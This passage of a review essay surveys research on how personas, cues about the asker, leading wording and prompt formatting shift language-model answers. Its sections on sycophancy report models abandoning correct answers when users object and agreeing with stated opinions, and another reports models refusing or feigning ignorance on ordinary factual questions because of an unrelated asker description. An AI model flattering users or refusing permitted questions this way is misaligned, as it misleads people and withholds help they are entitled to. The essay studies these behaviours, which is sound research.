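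The recommended action differed between the two prompts, which is hard to explain if both pointed to the same speaker. Perhaps "You are a native Korean speaker" mainly calls up text in which people describe Koreans to English readers, while a Korean question calls up text that Koreans wrote for each other. But someone who asks in Korean also probably has a Korean boyfriend and lives among other Koreans, so an adviser whose own character never changed might sensibly suggest a gentler approach. The experiment changed the likely speaker and the likely asker together, so we can't tell whether the speaker changed or the same speaker adapted to a different asker. Won and Hu also warn that their results aren't evidence about how real speakers of these languages give advice, so we don't know which set of answers is closer to the advice they would give.

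Studies that vary language and nationality separately suggest that the two interact. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) found that asking in Chinese and assigning a Chinese persona each moved models' answers towards those of Chinese respondents. On one of its two surveys, a language that matched the persona also helped the models adopt it. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) gave the user's country instead of assigning one to the model. Also using the local language made Claude's answers less individualist and Gemini's more individualist. Changing the language doesn't always change the default respondent. In *Calibrated to Whom?* (2026), when the prompt named no identity, the system tested gave answers close to those of its own American personas, as much in Arabic as in English.

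### When one trait changes another

In *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that changing a simulated user's attitude to risk could change whether the model chose a phone case in vivid tangerine or muted pewter, even though enjoying risk does not indicate a favourite colour. Unrelated choices shifted in this way in all thirteen models they tested.

This isn't necessarily a mistake. If people who like risk also tend to like bright colours, a network that infers a whole person from one trait should shift its guess about the others. So the researchers ran three versions of the prompt. One left the user's colour preference unstated, one gave a definite preference, and one said the user had no consistent preference. They counted a choice as sensitive if changing the user's attitude to risk moved its probability by more than 15 percentage points.

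When the prompt stated a definite preference, at most 3.6% of the 477 test cases were sensitive in any of five open models. When the prompt said there was no preference, between 37.7% and 76.3% were. Ren and colleagues call this difference the neutrality gap. A user's attitude to time also affected whether the model preferred a horizontal or a vertical layout, so the gap isn't limited to risk and colour. It varied widely between models. When the choice was between equally vivid reds and blues, risk had almost no effect on two models but still shifted the answers of two others on more than four-fifths of the items.

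The models could usually report correctly that the user had no preference, but they still chose differently. This matters for research that uses simulated people. In one experiment, the models chose between a volatile fund and a stable one, and the prompt said that the brochure colours were random. A persona who liked risk was 95 percentage points more likely than a cautious one to choose the volatile fund when that fund had the vivid brochure, but only 69.5 points more likely when the colours were swapped. The difference came from three of the five models. A researcher who ran only one version would have measured some effect of brochure colour along with the effect of risk preference.

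The spillover could be evidence of a whole simulated person or of a stereotype. Argyle and colleagues have some of the best evidence for a person. They gave GPT-3 a respondent's answers to eleven survey questions and had it predict the twelfth, then compared how strongly each pair of answers was related in the simulated and human data. The strengths were very similar on average. Answers that were only weakly related in people were also weakly related in GPT-3, which would not happen if the model linked traits indiscriminately.

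The neutrality gap is harder to fit with a person. Once we know that someone has no leaning in colour, their appetite for risk should tell us almost nothing more about their phone case. A network that combined the two sentences into one character would therefore stop using risk to choose a colour. Instead, the shifts almost always had the same direction as when the prompt left colour out, as if the association between risk and bright things had survived the correction. (Real people who claim to have no preference may also have one, but Ren and colleagues didn't compare the models with people.)

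The researchers also looked inside the five open models to find where the influence entered. They blocked the attention connections through which the network draws on the sentence about risk. Blocking them while the network processed the options and selected one reduced the unwanted shift by 72% to 88%. Blocking them while it processed the sentence about colour didn't reliably reduce the shift. The network therefore appears to go back to the sentence about risk when it processes the options and select the one that fits it best, rather than first building a complete character and then working out what that character would like.

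That sounds more like a stereotype, though it doesn't rule out a speaker. In the game of twenty questions, the chatbot hadn't chosen an object until it had to name one, and a character could likewise take shape only as each choice comes up. The result is evidence against a character with fixed preferences from the start. There is also no easy fix, because the network uses the same connections when risk is relevant. Blocking the most influential fifth of them cut the average shift from 0.33 to 0.10, but also halved the effect of risk on decisions that should depend on it.

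Harry and Feng (2026), in *Personas Are Not People*, reject the idea that a list of traits can specify a person. Someone may be formal at work and joke at dinner, and personality researchers find that most variation in trait-related behaviour occurs within people, not between them. A resident who distrusts the authorities may ignore a flood warning from the city but leave at once when a neighbour knocks. Harry and Feng argue that no fixed persona, however detailed, can reproduce what is specific to one person's reactions, and they prove a version of this under two assumptions. The conclusion seems too strong in practice, since a profile could mention the neighbour. Their alternative, which first selects an identity such as "parent" to suit the situation, came closer to the real amount of variation within people, but no system they tested captured individual people's reactions to any useful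 degree.

### What averaging over wordings can fix

A survey researcher might reply that human answers also depend on wording, and that pollsters deal with this by asking a question in several ways. If each phrasing of a persona adds its own error, averaging the answers across phrasings should partly cancel those errors, and the average could be useful even when no single wording is reliable.

*Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of how large those errors are. The researchers had ten models take part in reconstructions of 12 classic experiments, and scored from 0 to 1 how well the simulated results matched the human ones on whether an effect existed and in which direction. For two models and two experiments, they also wrote three versions of the same demographic prompt. The table compares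 the spread in scores across those versions with the spread across four kinds of participant prompt: no description, an instruction to act as a human participant, added demographic details, and a full backstory. Spreads are in hundredths of a point.

| Model | Experiment | Spread across three wordings | Spread across four descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Nemo | Anchoring | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| Mistral Nemo | Views on campus drinking | 6.0 | 13.0 |
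| DeepSeek V3.2 | Anchoring | 1.3 | 8.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Views on campus drinking | 13.3 | 24.4 |

Wording mattered less than the content of the description in all four cases, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to average across wordings. But four results tend to spread more widely than three by chance alone, so the comparison slightly favours this conclusion. A spread of 13 is also large on a scale that runs to 100. The test didn't measure whether averaging the three versions brought the results closer to the human ones.

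The same study also tested a kind of averaging over models instead of wordings. When Liu and colleagues drew each simulated participant at random from one of the ten models, the mixture scored 0.52, and only one of the ten models scored higher alone. They estimated by simulation that a fresh sample of people would have scored about 0.85. Mixing therefore protected against choosing a bad model, but it didn't make the simulated participants especially similar to people.

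Averaging across phrasings only removes errors that differ from one phrasing to the next. Suppose renting changes support for a policy by 0.5 log-odds in real people, and three phrasings of the persona give 0.9, 1.1 and 1.3 in a model. The average, 1.1, is steadier than a single measurement, but it is still more than twice the true effect, and a hundred more phrasings with the same bias wouldn't bring it closer.

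Several of the errors described above are shared in this way. Paraphrasing the statement of neutrality didn't reliably remove the spillover that Ren and colleagues found, and the shifts didn't cancel across items because they were mostly in the same direction. In Won and Hu's study, all three versions of the native-speaker persona recommended confrontation more often than the models did when answering in Korean. Averaging the three would give a more dependable estimate of what the persona says in English, but that estimate would still differ from the answer in Korean.

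## Questions that name no role: cues about the asker and leading wording

Most people who type a question into a chat system don't assign it a role, but their vocabulary and spelling hint at who is writing and how carefully, and a phrase such as "doesn't it?" reveals the answer they hope for. These cues are harder to interpret than "You are an economist" because they mostly describe the person asking, not the respondent the model simulates.

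### Flawed code at the start of a file

That difficulty disappears when one person is assumed to have written both parts. OpenAI trained a version of GPT further on code from GitHub and called it Codex. A programmer supplied the beginning of a program and Codex wrote the rest. According to *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), when the prompt contained subtle bugs, Codex tended to write worse code than it was capable of, even if the prompt also told it to write correct code. The gap grew with the size of the model.

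*Inverse Scaling* (2023) explains this as imitation. In the training data, bugs are more likely after buggy code than after clean code, so a network predicts the data better if it continues buggy code with more bugs. On the Bayesian account, the bugs are evidence that a careless programmer wrote the file, and the same programmer will write the next line.

A larger network should be better at recognising a careless author, which could explain why the gap grows with size. But the gap would also grow if all the models were equally sensitive to the bugs, because larger models wrote more correct code overall. If bugs spoiled a third of a model's correct programs, a model that normally succeeded 30% of the time would lose 10 points, and one that succeeded 60% of the time would lose 20.

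A follow-up, *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023), found a far larger drop in four models with 350 million to 6 billion parameters. On one benchmark, their completions passed the tests 41.1% to 54.9% of the time after a clean opening, but only 0.5% to 3.1% of the time after an opening with a potential bug. Yet the most common completions stayed the same, so the models apparently wrote the usual ending even though it no longer worked. For example, if an early line starts a running total at 1 instead of 0, the usual remaining lines will give the wrong total no matter who writes them. A careless speaker would also make new mistakes in code that doesn't depend on the bug, so those mistakes are better evidence that the model is simulating one.

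Of the cues in this section, bugs in a code prompt are probably the most likely to change which speaker the model simulates. Codex had no Assistant persona, and the presumed writer of the answer was whoever wrote the bugs. In a chat, the user and the Assistant are different writers, so a badly written question doesn't have to lead to a badly informed answer.

### The same question in another style

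In *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking*, Truong, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) tested whether it does. They used three benchmarks covering questions about a passage, common-sense reasoning and data-science programming. A language model rewrote each item as 1,200 different people might have put it. The researchers invented these people by combining 100 characters with 12 details of age, education, native language, or gender and sexual identity. The model had to keep all the information and use correct English, and a further check removed versions that no longer supported the original answer. Ten open models then answered the questions.

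The paper reports average differences of 20, 11 and 28 percentage points between the best and worst quarters of personas on the three benchmarks, but these look like relative differences. Qwen-3-32b's accuracy fell from 0.78 to 0.73 on the common-sense questions and from 0.18 to 0.12 on programming. The best styles were academic and technical, while the worst had shorter, simpler sentences at about a middle-school reading level and more expressions of doubt. Fourteen personas were in the bottom quarter for at least six of the ten models on all three benchmarks. Nine of them had less than a high-school education and four were elderly.

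The models may have inferred from simple, hesitant prose that an expert was less likely to be answering. But all ten models read the same rewritten text, so they might also have agreed about which personas were worst because those versions were harder to follow. Answers to the passage questions were scored by their similarity to a reference answer written for the original passage, so a model that copied a phrase from the rewritten passage could lose marks without being wrong. These results show that style affects a benchmark score, but they can't show whether the models were imitating a less capable speaker or reading a harder text.

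### Askers who describe themselves

Users also tell a model who they are. In *Who's Asking?*, Akpinar, Lee and colleagues (2025) put a first-person description before factual questions from five datasets, whose answers shouldn't depend on the asker. Some descriptions suited the question, such as a trainee in chronobiology asking where a pioneer of the field had studied. They drew others at random from a large collection, such as an aspiring shipbroker, and these had nothing to do with the question. All six models had a system prompt telling them to be objective question-answering assistants. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for some of the models.

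| Dataset | Model | No description | On-topic asker | Unrelated asker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedQA (biomedical research) | Claude Sonnet 3 | 40.2 | 47.6 | 18.1 |
| PubMedQA | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 53.2 | 55.0 | 44.1 |
| PubMedQA | DeepSeek-R1 | 45.1 | 47.8 | 41.8 |
| TriviaQA (general trivia) | Claude Sonnet 3 | 87.6 | 85.5 | 60.0 |
| TriviaQA | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 92.8 | 92.9 | 92.3 |

The oldest Claude model was affected most. On a third dataset, SimpleQA, an unrelated description reduced its accuracy by 58% with the system prompt and by 89% without it. Newer models were steadier, except on the biomedical questions.

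Akpinar and colleagues then used another model to help sort 2,000 cases in which adding an unrelated description had changed whether the answer was correct. The model claimed not to know the answer in 868 cases. In 565 it remarked that the question didn't match the asker's background, and in 206 it refused to answer for that reason (the categories overlap). One model declined to name the country whose parliament is called the Vouli because the asker was described as a skilled safecracker. The model took on the asker's identity in only 35 cases. For example, when an orthodontist asked which river flows through the Iron Gate, it replied that its own knowledge focused on dentistry.

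Those 35 cases are a change of speaker, made by mistake, because the description was of the user. In most of the rest, the Assistant seems to have misjudged what it should tell this particular person, which is a change of reply. The claims of ignorance are less clear. When a retiree asked about Parkinson's disease, one model described itself as an AI assistant "without medical training", although it had answered the same question correctly when told nothing about the asker. It was still speaking as the Assistant, but it may have been a version with less to say about medicine, which would fit the weak reading of a change of speaker, or it may equally have been making an excuse.

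The asker's supposed competence mattered too. On trivia questions, Claude Sonnet 3 scored 78.3% when the asker was a sceptic and 49.4% when the asker was someone who believed things without checking. Claude Sonnet 3.5 scored above 91% with both. Claude Sonnet 3 often lectured credulous askers in a patronising tone instead of answering. Even a drop this large doesn't require a less knowledgeable speaker, because a human teacher might also lecture a gullible student without knowing any less.

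### Stated opinions and what the model makes of them

Some wording describes the asker's opinion. Researchers call it sycophancy when a model shifts its answer towards what the user seems to believe or want. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), Perez and colleagues found that large base models already tended to agree with opinions the user had stated, and that post-training on human ratings neither increased nor removed this tendency.

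A year later, in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma and colleagues compared a model's answers to factual questions with and without a guess from the user. They also challenged the model's answers, for example by asking "Are you sure?" In this and similar studies, chat models dropped between 10% and 80% of their correct answers when challenged. Sharma and colleagues found that both people and the models trained to predict their ratings rated replies more highly when they affirmed the user, so post-training would reward the Assistant for agreeing.

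One study traced sycophancy to the original training text and the other to post-training. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* that the two studies were partly measuring different behaviours. The team tested 13 versions of five families of small open models, from base model to release, on multiple-choice questions.

They measured shifts in log-odds because a count of changed answers depends on both how far the user's opinion moved the model and how large a lead the model's own answer had to begin with. The same shift can overturn an answer with a small lead and leave one with a large lead in place. Post-training made the initial lead between about two and twenty times larger, so released models changed their answers less often than base models did, even though the user's opinion shifted their log-odds at least as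 much.

The base models also gave different sources different weight, and the ranking of sources mostly stayed the same after post-training. In ten selected comparisons, such as a professor against an unreliable stranger, the direction was the same before and after post-training in 196 of 200 cases. However, much of the effect didn't depend on anyone's opinion. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" produced between half and all of the movement that a professor's endorsement of B did. That sentence adds no information to the list of options, so this part of the effect looks like a prompt artifact.

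When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the base models mostly kept their answers. The post-trained models gave up more than half of the correct answers they had been less confident in, and some they had been confident in. If the user's reply named a wrong option instead, the post-trained models switched to it on 61% to 100% of the questions they had got right, compared with 12% to 52% when the same sentence came before the question. Yao and colleagues conclude that post-training adds this behaviour, which makes it a trait of the Assistant. An Assistant with this trait can give way to an objection while remaining the same speaker throughout the conversation.

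Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, question whether the user's approval has much to do with why models change their answers. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 factual questions that the models could answer correctly, then added a claim that a wrong option was right. The models adopted the wrong option far more often when an expert or a reference work supported it than when the user did. They also followed a source more often when the prompt described it as having a better record of accuracy. When the user and a credible source backed different wrong options, the models that changed their answers usually sided with the source.

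The researchers also told the models either that the user would see the answer or that only an independent grader would. The user's claim shifted the models' answers by similar amounts in both cases. This counts against the explanation that the models adjust their answers to suit whoever will read them. It doesn't rule out that post-training taught the models to agree with users, since a trained habit can persist without a reward.

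In two smaller open models, the researchers zeroed 1,000 weights that supported sycophantic answers. The models then gave in to users less often, but they also accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources. When the researchers repeated the search for weights using only claims from reliable sources, about a third of the selected weights were the same, compared with 70% to 85% when they repeated the original search with new examples. The mechanisms for giving in to users and for accepting reliable corrections therefore seem related but not identical.

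On this account, a new claim in the prompt changes the reply of a speaker who takes other people's claims as evidence and trusts users too much. The results in *When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), which tested seven older models of roughly 7 billion parameters, fit this account less well. The models agreed with wrong opinions 63.7% of the time on average, and it made almost no difference whether the user claimed to be a beginner or a professor, although a speaker weighing evidence should care about the user's expertise. The models also agreed more often when the opinion began with "I believe" than with "They believe".

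Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, likewise found that a user's claimed expertise mattered little. They compared 21 ways of stating an opinion on 42,000 factual questions and 14 open models. A wrong opinion lowered average accuracy most, by 29 points to 28%, when the user wrote "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?" The next most damaging form attributed the opinion to an expert and lowered accuracy by 16 points. But in the "we" version the user says what "we" think and then asks for it, so a model that answers X has in a sense answered correctly. Opinions that the user was "not very sure" of had the least influence.

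### Questions and statements

Many questions people ask chatbots have no correct answer. In *Ask don't tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) wrote 40 debatable yes/no questions about hobbies, relationships, mental health and medicine, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds. They then wrote ten more versions of each question, presenting the same idea or its opposite as a plain statement, a belief or a conviction. They attributed the beliefs and convictions to either "I" or "the user". GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 replied to all 440 prompts, and two models scored each reply for flattery, excessive agreement and similar faults.

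Replies scored close to zero for sycophancy when the user asked a question, and 24 percentage points higher when the user expressed a statement, belief or conviction instead. The score rose in that order, as the user sounded more certain, and was higher when the wording used "I" rather than "the user". Having a model turn the user's statement into a question before answering reduced sycophancy more than telling the model not to be sycophantic.

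A plain question gives the model no opinion to agree with, so a low score for excessive agreement is partly built into the comparison and would appear even if the Assistant's habit of agreeing stayed the same. The rise in score when the asker expresses conviction rather than belief is more informative, because both versions state an opinion. But it could still come from an unchanged Assistant that is reluctant to contradict someone who sounds convinced.

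The way a user asks for agreement may affect a model's answer as much as whether they ask. In *SyPS*, Huang, Fu and Ren (2026) presented nine open models with the same social situations but varied the opening remarks. Requests for validation and expressions of distress often made the models more likely to take the user's side.

### "Right?" and "maybe?"

"Rent control helps tenants, doesn't it?" is part statement and part question, and linguists call its last two words a tag. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (Parikh, 2026) tested two other tags on 106 models from more than twenty companies. The prompts concerned 20 personal decisions, each with two reasonable options. Half were matters of taste, such as what to name a cat, and half were more consequential, such as which job to take. The models could answer only yes or no.

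Suppose the options are Luna and Willow. The neutral prompt states that the user is choosing a name for a new cat and includes the question "Is Luna the better choice?" The tagged versions are "Luna is the better choice, right?" and "Luna is the better choice, maybe?" Parikh also asked each version with Willow in place of Luna and averaged the results. A model that prefers Luna will agree more about Luna and less about Willow, so averaging cancels out that preference.

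He repeated all this with two other wordings of the neutral question. One named both options first. The other asked whether the user should go with Luna, and a model can say yes to that without rating Luna above Willow. The table gives the average percentage of answers that agreed.

| Wording | Neutral | "right?" | "maybe?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Luna the better choice? | 48 | 41 | 68 |
| The same, with both options named | 31 | 29 | 59 |
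| Should I go with Luna? | 71 | 54 | 75 |

In every wording, "maybe?" drew more agreement than "right?" With the first wording, the gap averaged 27 points and appeared in 103 of the 106 models. This seems to contradict Seo and colleagues, whose models were least swayed by an unsure user. But "Luna is the better choice, maybe?" can also mean that Luna *might* be better, and a person could sensibly agree to that about both names. Under "maybe?", the agreement rates for Luna and Willow add up to 136%, but they should total at most 100% if the question is taken to ask which name is actually better. The third wording is less open to this reading, and its gap was 21 points, mostly because "right?" lowered agreement.

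The effect of "right?" compared with the neutral question was less consistent. With the first wording, 35 models agreed significantly less when the user added the tag and 8 agreed significantly more. The tag tended to lower agreement in newer models. It raised agreement by 4 points in GPT-3.5 Turbo and lowered it by 28 in GPT-6.1 Sol. Among the Claude models, the effect went from a rise of 7 points in Claude 3 Haiku to a fall of 39 in Claude Sonnet 5.5. When the question was whether the user should go with Luna, the tag lowered agreement in models of every generation, and release order no longer predicted the size of the drop.

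Part of the older models' agreement was an artifact of the answer wording. When Parikh replaced "yes" and "no" with the letters A and B, the tag's effect on one older model, MythoMax, shrank from 32 points to 4, so most of the effect had come from a tendency to say "yes". The newer models still resisted the tag after this change. Their resistance may not always be disagreement, because a model that declines to choose a name for a stranger's cat also has to answer "no". A reader checked 47 longer replies that began with "no" and found that 24 were refusals or some form of "it depends".

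### Whether models assume that users want reassurance

Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) propose in *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* that sycophancy comes from a mistaken assumption about the user. If a friend asks "Did I mess up?", we may assume they want comfort. A model trained on human conversation may make the same assumption about a user who wants an honest assessment.

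The researchers asked models to describe the likely state of mind of each message's writer. For messages about personal problems, "seeking validation" was the most common two-word phrase in the descriptions. For ordinary chatbot requests, the common phrases mostly concerned creative writing. The models also scored each message from 0 to 1 on nine assumptions, such as that the user wanted emotional support, wanted information or was in the right.

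They then trained linear probes to predict these scores from the activations of two Llama models while the models processed the message. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the probes explained 64% of the variation in the scores on average, and 91% for emotional support. When the researchers steered along the probes' directions to strengthen the assumption that the user wanted validation or support, the model validated the user more. It validated the user less when they strengthened the assumption that the user wanted information or practical help.

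In one exception, strengthening the model's assumption that the user wanted objectivity made its replies vaguer, perhaps because it became less likely to give an opinion. Steering also had only weak effects on factual sycophancy, so the explanation may not extend to cases where a user gets a trivia question wrong.

A survey may explain the mistaken assumption. When people read messages that hinted at a wish for reassurance, they thought the writer wanted emotional support or encouragement 94% of the time if the message was to another person. When they imagined asking an AI system the same thing, the figure was 58%. The models' assumptions about their users were closer to the 94% figure.

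If Cheng and colleagues are right, the same speaker changes its reply to suit what it assumes the asker wants, but their steering results don't establish this. They acknowledge that their directions could capture a related feature of the language, or another cause of both the assumption and the reply. For example, a direction associated with people who need comfort might also be associated with comforting speakers, and adding it to the activations would then change who is answering.

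### The same wish without a tag

Parikh tested a related idea, that newer models detect when a user is seeking agreement and resist. He replaced the tag "right?" with a plain statement of the same preference: "I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?" Both wordings reveal what the user wants to hear, so a model that responds to that should treat them alike, but they had opposite effects. The plain statement raised agreement by an average of 24 points, and raised it in 105 of the 106 models. GPT-5.6 Luna agreed 28 points less than usual with "right?" and 48 points more with "I've settled on Luna".

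The models might have avoided criticising the decision simply because the user had already made it. To test this, Parikh gave 45 of the models a version in which the user was only "leaning toward" Luna. Of the 17 that resisted the tag, 15 agreed at least as often as they did with the neutral question. The tag "correct?" had much the same effect as "right?" in each model. He concludes that the resistant models respond to the grammatical construction, though he can't tell whether they learned a superficial cue or make a judgement that happens to coincide with the tag.

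This is a good objection to the idea that these models detect a wish for validation and push back against it. It is a weaker objection to Cheng and colleagues' finding that models assume such a wish and go along with it, since they would predict roughly the 24-point rise. Their evidence also comes from open-ended advice, where a model can comfort someone without endorsing what they did, which it can't do when forced to answer yes or no.

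The two prompts also differ in a way that has nothing to do with wishes. In a matter of taste, someone's having settled on Luna is a reason to think Luna is the better choice *for them*. A speaker who takes users' claims as evidence, as Shapira and colleagues describe, could reasonably agree more. The tag implies the same preference but asks for confirmation, so a careful speaker might change its reply and decline to confirm something it can't know. This caution doesn't explain why the same speaker becomes so obliging when the user writes "maybe?"

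### Tags before and after post-training

If a tag worked by suggesting a different kind of person, base models should show the effect most clearly, because they have not been trained to answer as the Assistant. Parikh tested the first wording on base and post-trained versions of four open models. The table gives the differences in percentage points.

| Model | "maybe?" minus "right?", base | The same, final version | Effect of "I've settled on", base | The same, final version |
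|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B | −3 | +13 | +19 | +36 |
| OLMo 3 7B | +5 | +10 | −1 | +18 |
| Tulu 3 8B | −4 | +22 | +2 | +24 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 0 | +28 | +17 | +31 |

All four models had a gap between "maybe?" and "right?" larger than sampling could explain, but only after post-training. In OLMo 3 7B, the gaps before and after post-training are close enough that the increase is uncertain. Two of the base models already showed clear agreement with a stated preference, in line with what Yao and colleagues found about claims placed before a question. The base version of OLMo 3.1 32B also agreed 9 points more with "right?" than with the neutral question, so a friendlier speaker may explain some of the agreement in that model. In the other three base models, "right?" had no clear effect.

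Post-training therefore seems to have made the Assistant more accommodating to tentative users than to confident ones. The network probably didn't learn the gap between "maybe?" and "right?" from the ways different people talk. However, none of the four open models resists "right?" after post-training, so they can't show where the resistance of newer commercial models comes from.

The weak reading, that "maybe?" makes the Assistant itself temporarily more agreeable, is still possible. Asking a neutral second question in the same conversation, such as whether coffee is better than tea, could help test this. Agreement with that question should rise above the usual rate of about 48% only if the tag had changed the Assistant's traits.

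## Wording effects that a change of speaker does not explain

When Parikh replaced "yes" and "no" with the letters A and B, most of the tag's effect on one older model disappeared. The user and the decision were the same in both versions, so the lost agreement is hard to describe as anyone's opinion. In other experiments, answers depend on the order of the options or on a single space after a colon. These are the clearest candidates for prompt artifacts, because prompts that differ only in option order or spacing should give almost the same evidence about who is answering.

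### Colons, spaces and the letter A

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, measured how much a model's accuracy depends on layout alone. They used rules to generate equivalent formats. A prompt might have "Passage:" and "Answer:" on separate lines, or "PASSAGE" and "ANSWER" on one line with two vertical bars between them. The rules could also change the style of the option numbers. On 53 tasks, with ten random formats for each, the median gap between the best and worst format was 7.5 percentage points. The largest gap, in LLaMA-2-13B, was 76 points. Accuracy still depended on format in larger models, with more worked examples, and after instruction training.

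Sclar and colleagues found that a format's accuracy in one model was only weakly related to its accuracy in another. This is evidence against explaining the effect of format by a change of speaker. If a tidy format helped by making a careful speaker more likely, perhaps because careful people write tidier documents, the same formats should help most models, since they learned from broadly similar text.

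Answers to opinion questions are no steadier. In *You don't need a personality test to know these models are unreliable*, Shu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) asked 17 models 693 yes/no questions from psychological questionnaires. When the prompt ended with a question mark instead of a colon, an average of only 60% of answers stayed the same, though GPT-4 reached 88%. In Falcon-7B, adding a space after the final colon cut the share of valid answers from 100% to zero, probably because many tokens begin with a space, so a prompt that already ends with one is unlike most of the text the model was trained on. Tokenization is part of how the model processes text, and human respondents have nothing like it.

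Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, tested whether models choose an answer for its content or for its letter. They gave 43 models 25 questions from the American Community Survey, a large US government questionnaire, and presented the answers in many orders. A model that chose by content alone would pick A half the time on a two-option question, but all the models departed substantially from this. People filling in written surveys tend to favour options near the top of the list, whereas the models favoured the letter A even when it was not at the top.

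Once the researchers averaged over the different orders, the base models' answers were close to an even split on every question. One question asked whether the respondent had given birth in the past year, and most real respondents answered no. A network simulating a random person from its training text should also mostly answer no, so the even split fits any realistic mixture of speakers poorly.

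Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that models generally appear closest to whichever group's answers are most evenly spread. This suggests a more mundane explanation for Santurkar and colleagues' finding that base models answered most like people with lower incomes and moderate politics.

Recent studies still find option effects. *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires* (2026) reports that a medical model chose A for 76% of questions when the prompt included worked examples, although A was correct for only 32%. It also found that the model answered only 23.4% of questions consistently across five orderings of the options. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found systematic order effects on opinion-poll questions in all the small open models it tested.

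### What the same changes do to people

Pollsters have long known that wording affects people's answers too. If models reacted to wording as people do, their sensitivity would be a point in favour of simulated respondents. *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested nine models for five known human biases. For example, people tend to agree with a statement when asked whether they agree, and they may answer differently when a question says "forbidden" instead of "not allowed". The researchers rewrote Pew poll questions to trigger each bias. They also misspelled the questions in ways that earlier research had found not to affect people, as in "Ovearll, do you tihnk sicence has made life eaiser".

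No model showed all five human biases, and every model reacted significantly to some of the misspellings. Compared with their base versions, the Llama 2 chat models reacted less to the wording changes that affect people and more to the misspellings. Where a misspelling affected both versions, its effect was on average 81% larger in the chat model. If the chat models were simulating a steadier Assistant, misspellings should have affected them less than the base versions. An Assistant might sensibly write more simply for someone who can't spell, but it would have no reason to change its view of science.

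Tjuatja and colleagues took the human data for this comparison from older studies. In *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, Li, Papay and Klinger (2025) gave people and five open models the same altered instructions for two tasks, rating how offensive a text was and naming the emotion in it. Ten people answered each item under each prompt, while each model answered 100 times. The table shows how far some changes moved the offensiveness ratings, on a measure where 0 means the two sets of answers were identical.

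| Change to the instructions | Five models | People |
|---|---|---|
| A different conjunction | 0.03 to 0.10 | 0.31 |
| A misspelled label | 0.09 to 0.51 | 0.29 |
| Labels in reverse order | 0.18 to 0.48 | 0.32 |
| A finer or coarser set of labels | 0.35 to 0.57 | 0.35 |

The human figures are all around 0.3, even for a trivial change of conjunction. Most of that is probably noise, since two groups of ten people will disagree even when given the same instructions. The models' figures vary much more with the type of change. Li and colleagues conclude that new sets of labels affect both people and models, while typos and label order affect people less.

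That seems right on the whole, but people's answers also shifted in places. When the researchers pooled all the items, reversing the labels had a statistically significant effect on people's offensiveness ratings, and misspelling the labels had one on their choice of emotion. With nine comparisons in each task, though, about one false positive would be expected overall. An order effect is therefore weak evidence that a model isn't simulating a person. A preference for the letter A wherever it appears is better evidence, because it doesn't match the human habit.

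### Personas against punctuation

An artifact of half a point on a five-point scale is a serious problem if a new persona moves the answer by a tenth of a point, and a smaller one if it moves the answer by two points. Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026), in *The Unsampled Truth*, measured both in one experiment. They used five personas, such as a 28-year-old who enjoys street photography, yoga and late-night coding. They then wrote five versions, meant to be equivalent, of each of four other parts of the prompt:

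- the description of the persona
- the instruction explaining the task
- the questionnaire item, such as "Is talkative" or "Is often chatting"
- the symbols for the five answers, such as 1 to 5, I to V or A to E

Using every combination gives 5⁵ = 3,125 prompts for each item. The researchers ran them on 13 open models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, using two personality questionnaires. The Big Five Inventory covers broad traits such as extraversion, and the Short Dark Triad covers narcissism, manipulativeness and psychopathy.

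For each prompt, they recorded the probability that the model gave to each of the five answers. To compare two prompts, they used the 1-Wasserstein distance, which is the least probability that has to move, multiplied by the number of steps it moves, to turn one set of answers into the other. For answers P and Q on a five-point scale, this is

W(P, Q) = Σ_k |F_P(k) − F_Q(k)|

where F_P(k) is the total probability that P gives to answers 1 to k. Suppose a model is 60% likely to answer "agree" and 40% "neutral" when the options are numbers, but 20% and 80% when they are letters. Then 40% of the probability has moved one step, and the distance is 0.4.

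With the persona and item held fixed, answers to two supposedly equivalent prompts differed by an average of 0.50 to 1.05 steps on the Big Five, depending on the model. In most models, changing the instruction or the option symbols changed the answers more than paraphrasing the persona or the item did. Qwen models were especially sensitive to instructions, and Llama models to symbols.

To compare these effects with the effect of the persona, Schwager and colleagues calculated how much of the total variation each component explained. They did this by grouping the 3,125 prompts by persona, for example, and checking how much smaller the squared distances were within the groups than overall. The result, R², is 0 if grouping by persona makes no difference and 1 if prompts with the same persona always get identical answers. The artifact share is then

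artifact share = (sum of R² for the four rewordings) / (that sum + R² for the persona)

In a hypothetical case, the instruction and the symbols each explain 0.15 of the variation, the two kinds of paraphrase explain 0.05 each, and the persona explains 0.30. The first four total 0.40, so the artifact share is 0.40 / 0.70, or about 57%. The share leaves out the remaining 0.30 of the variation, which comes from combinations, such as an instruction that matters only when the options are letters.

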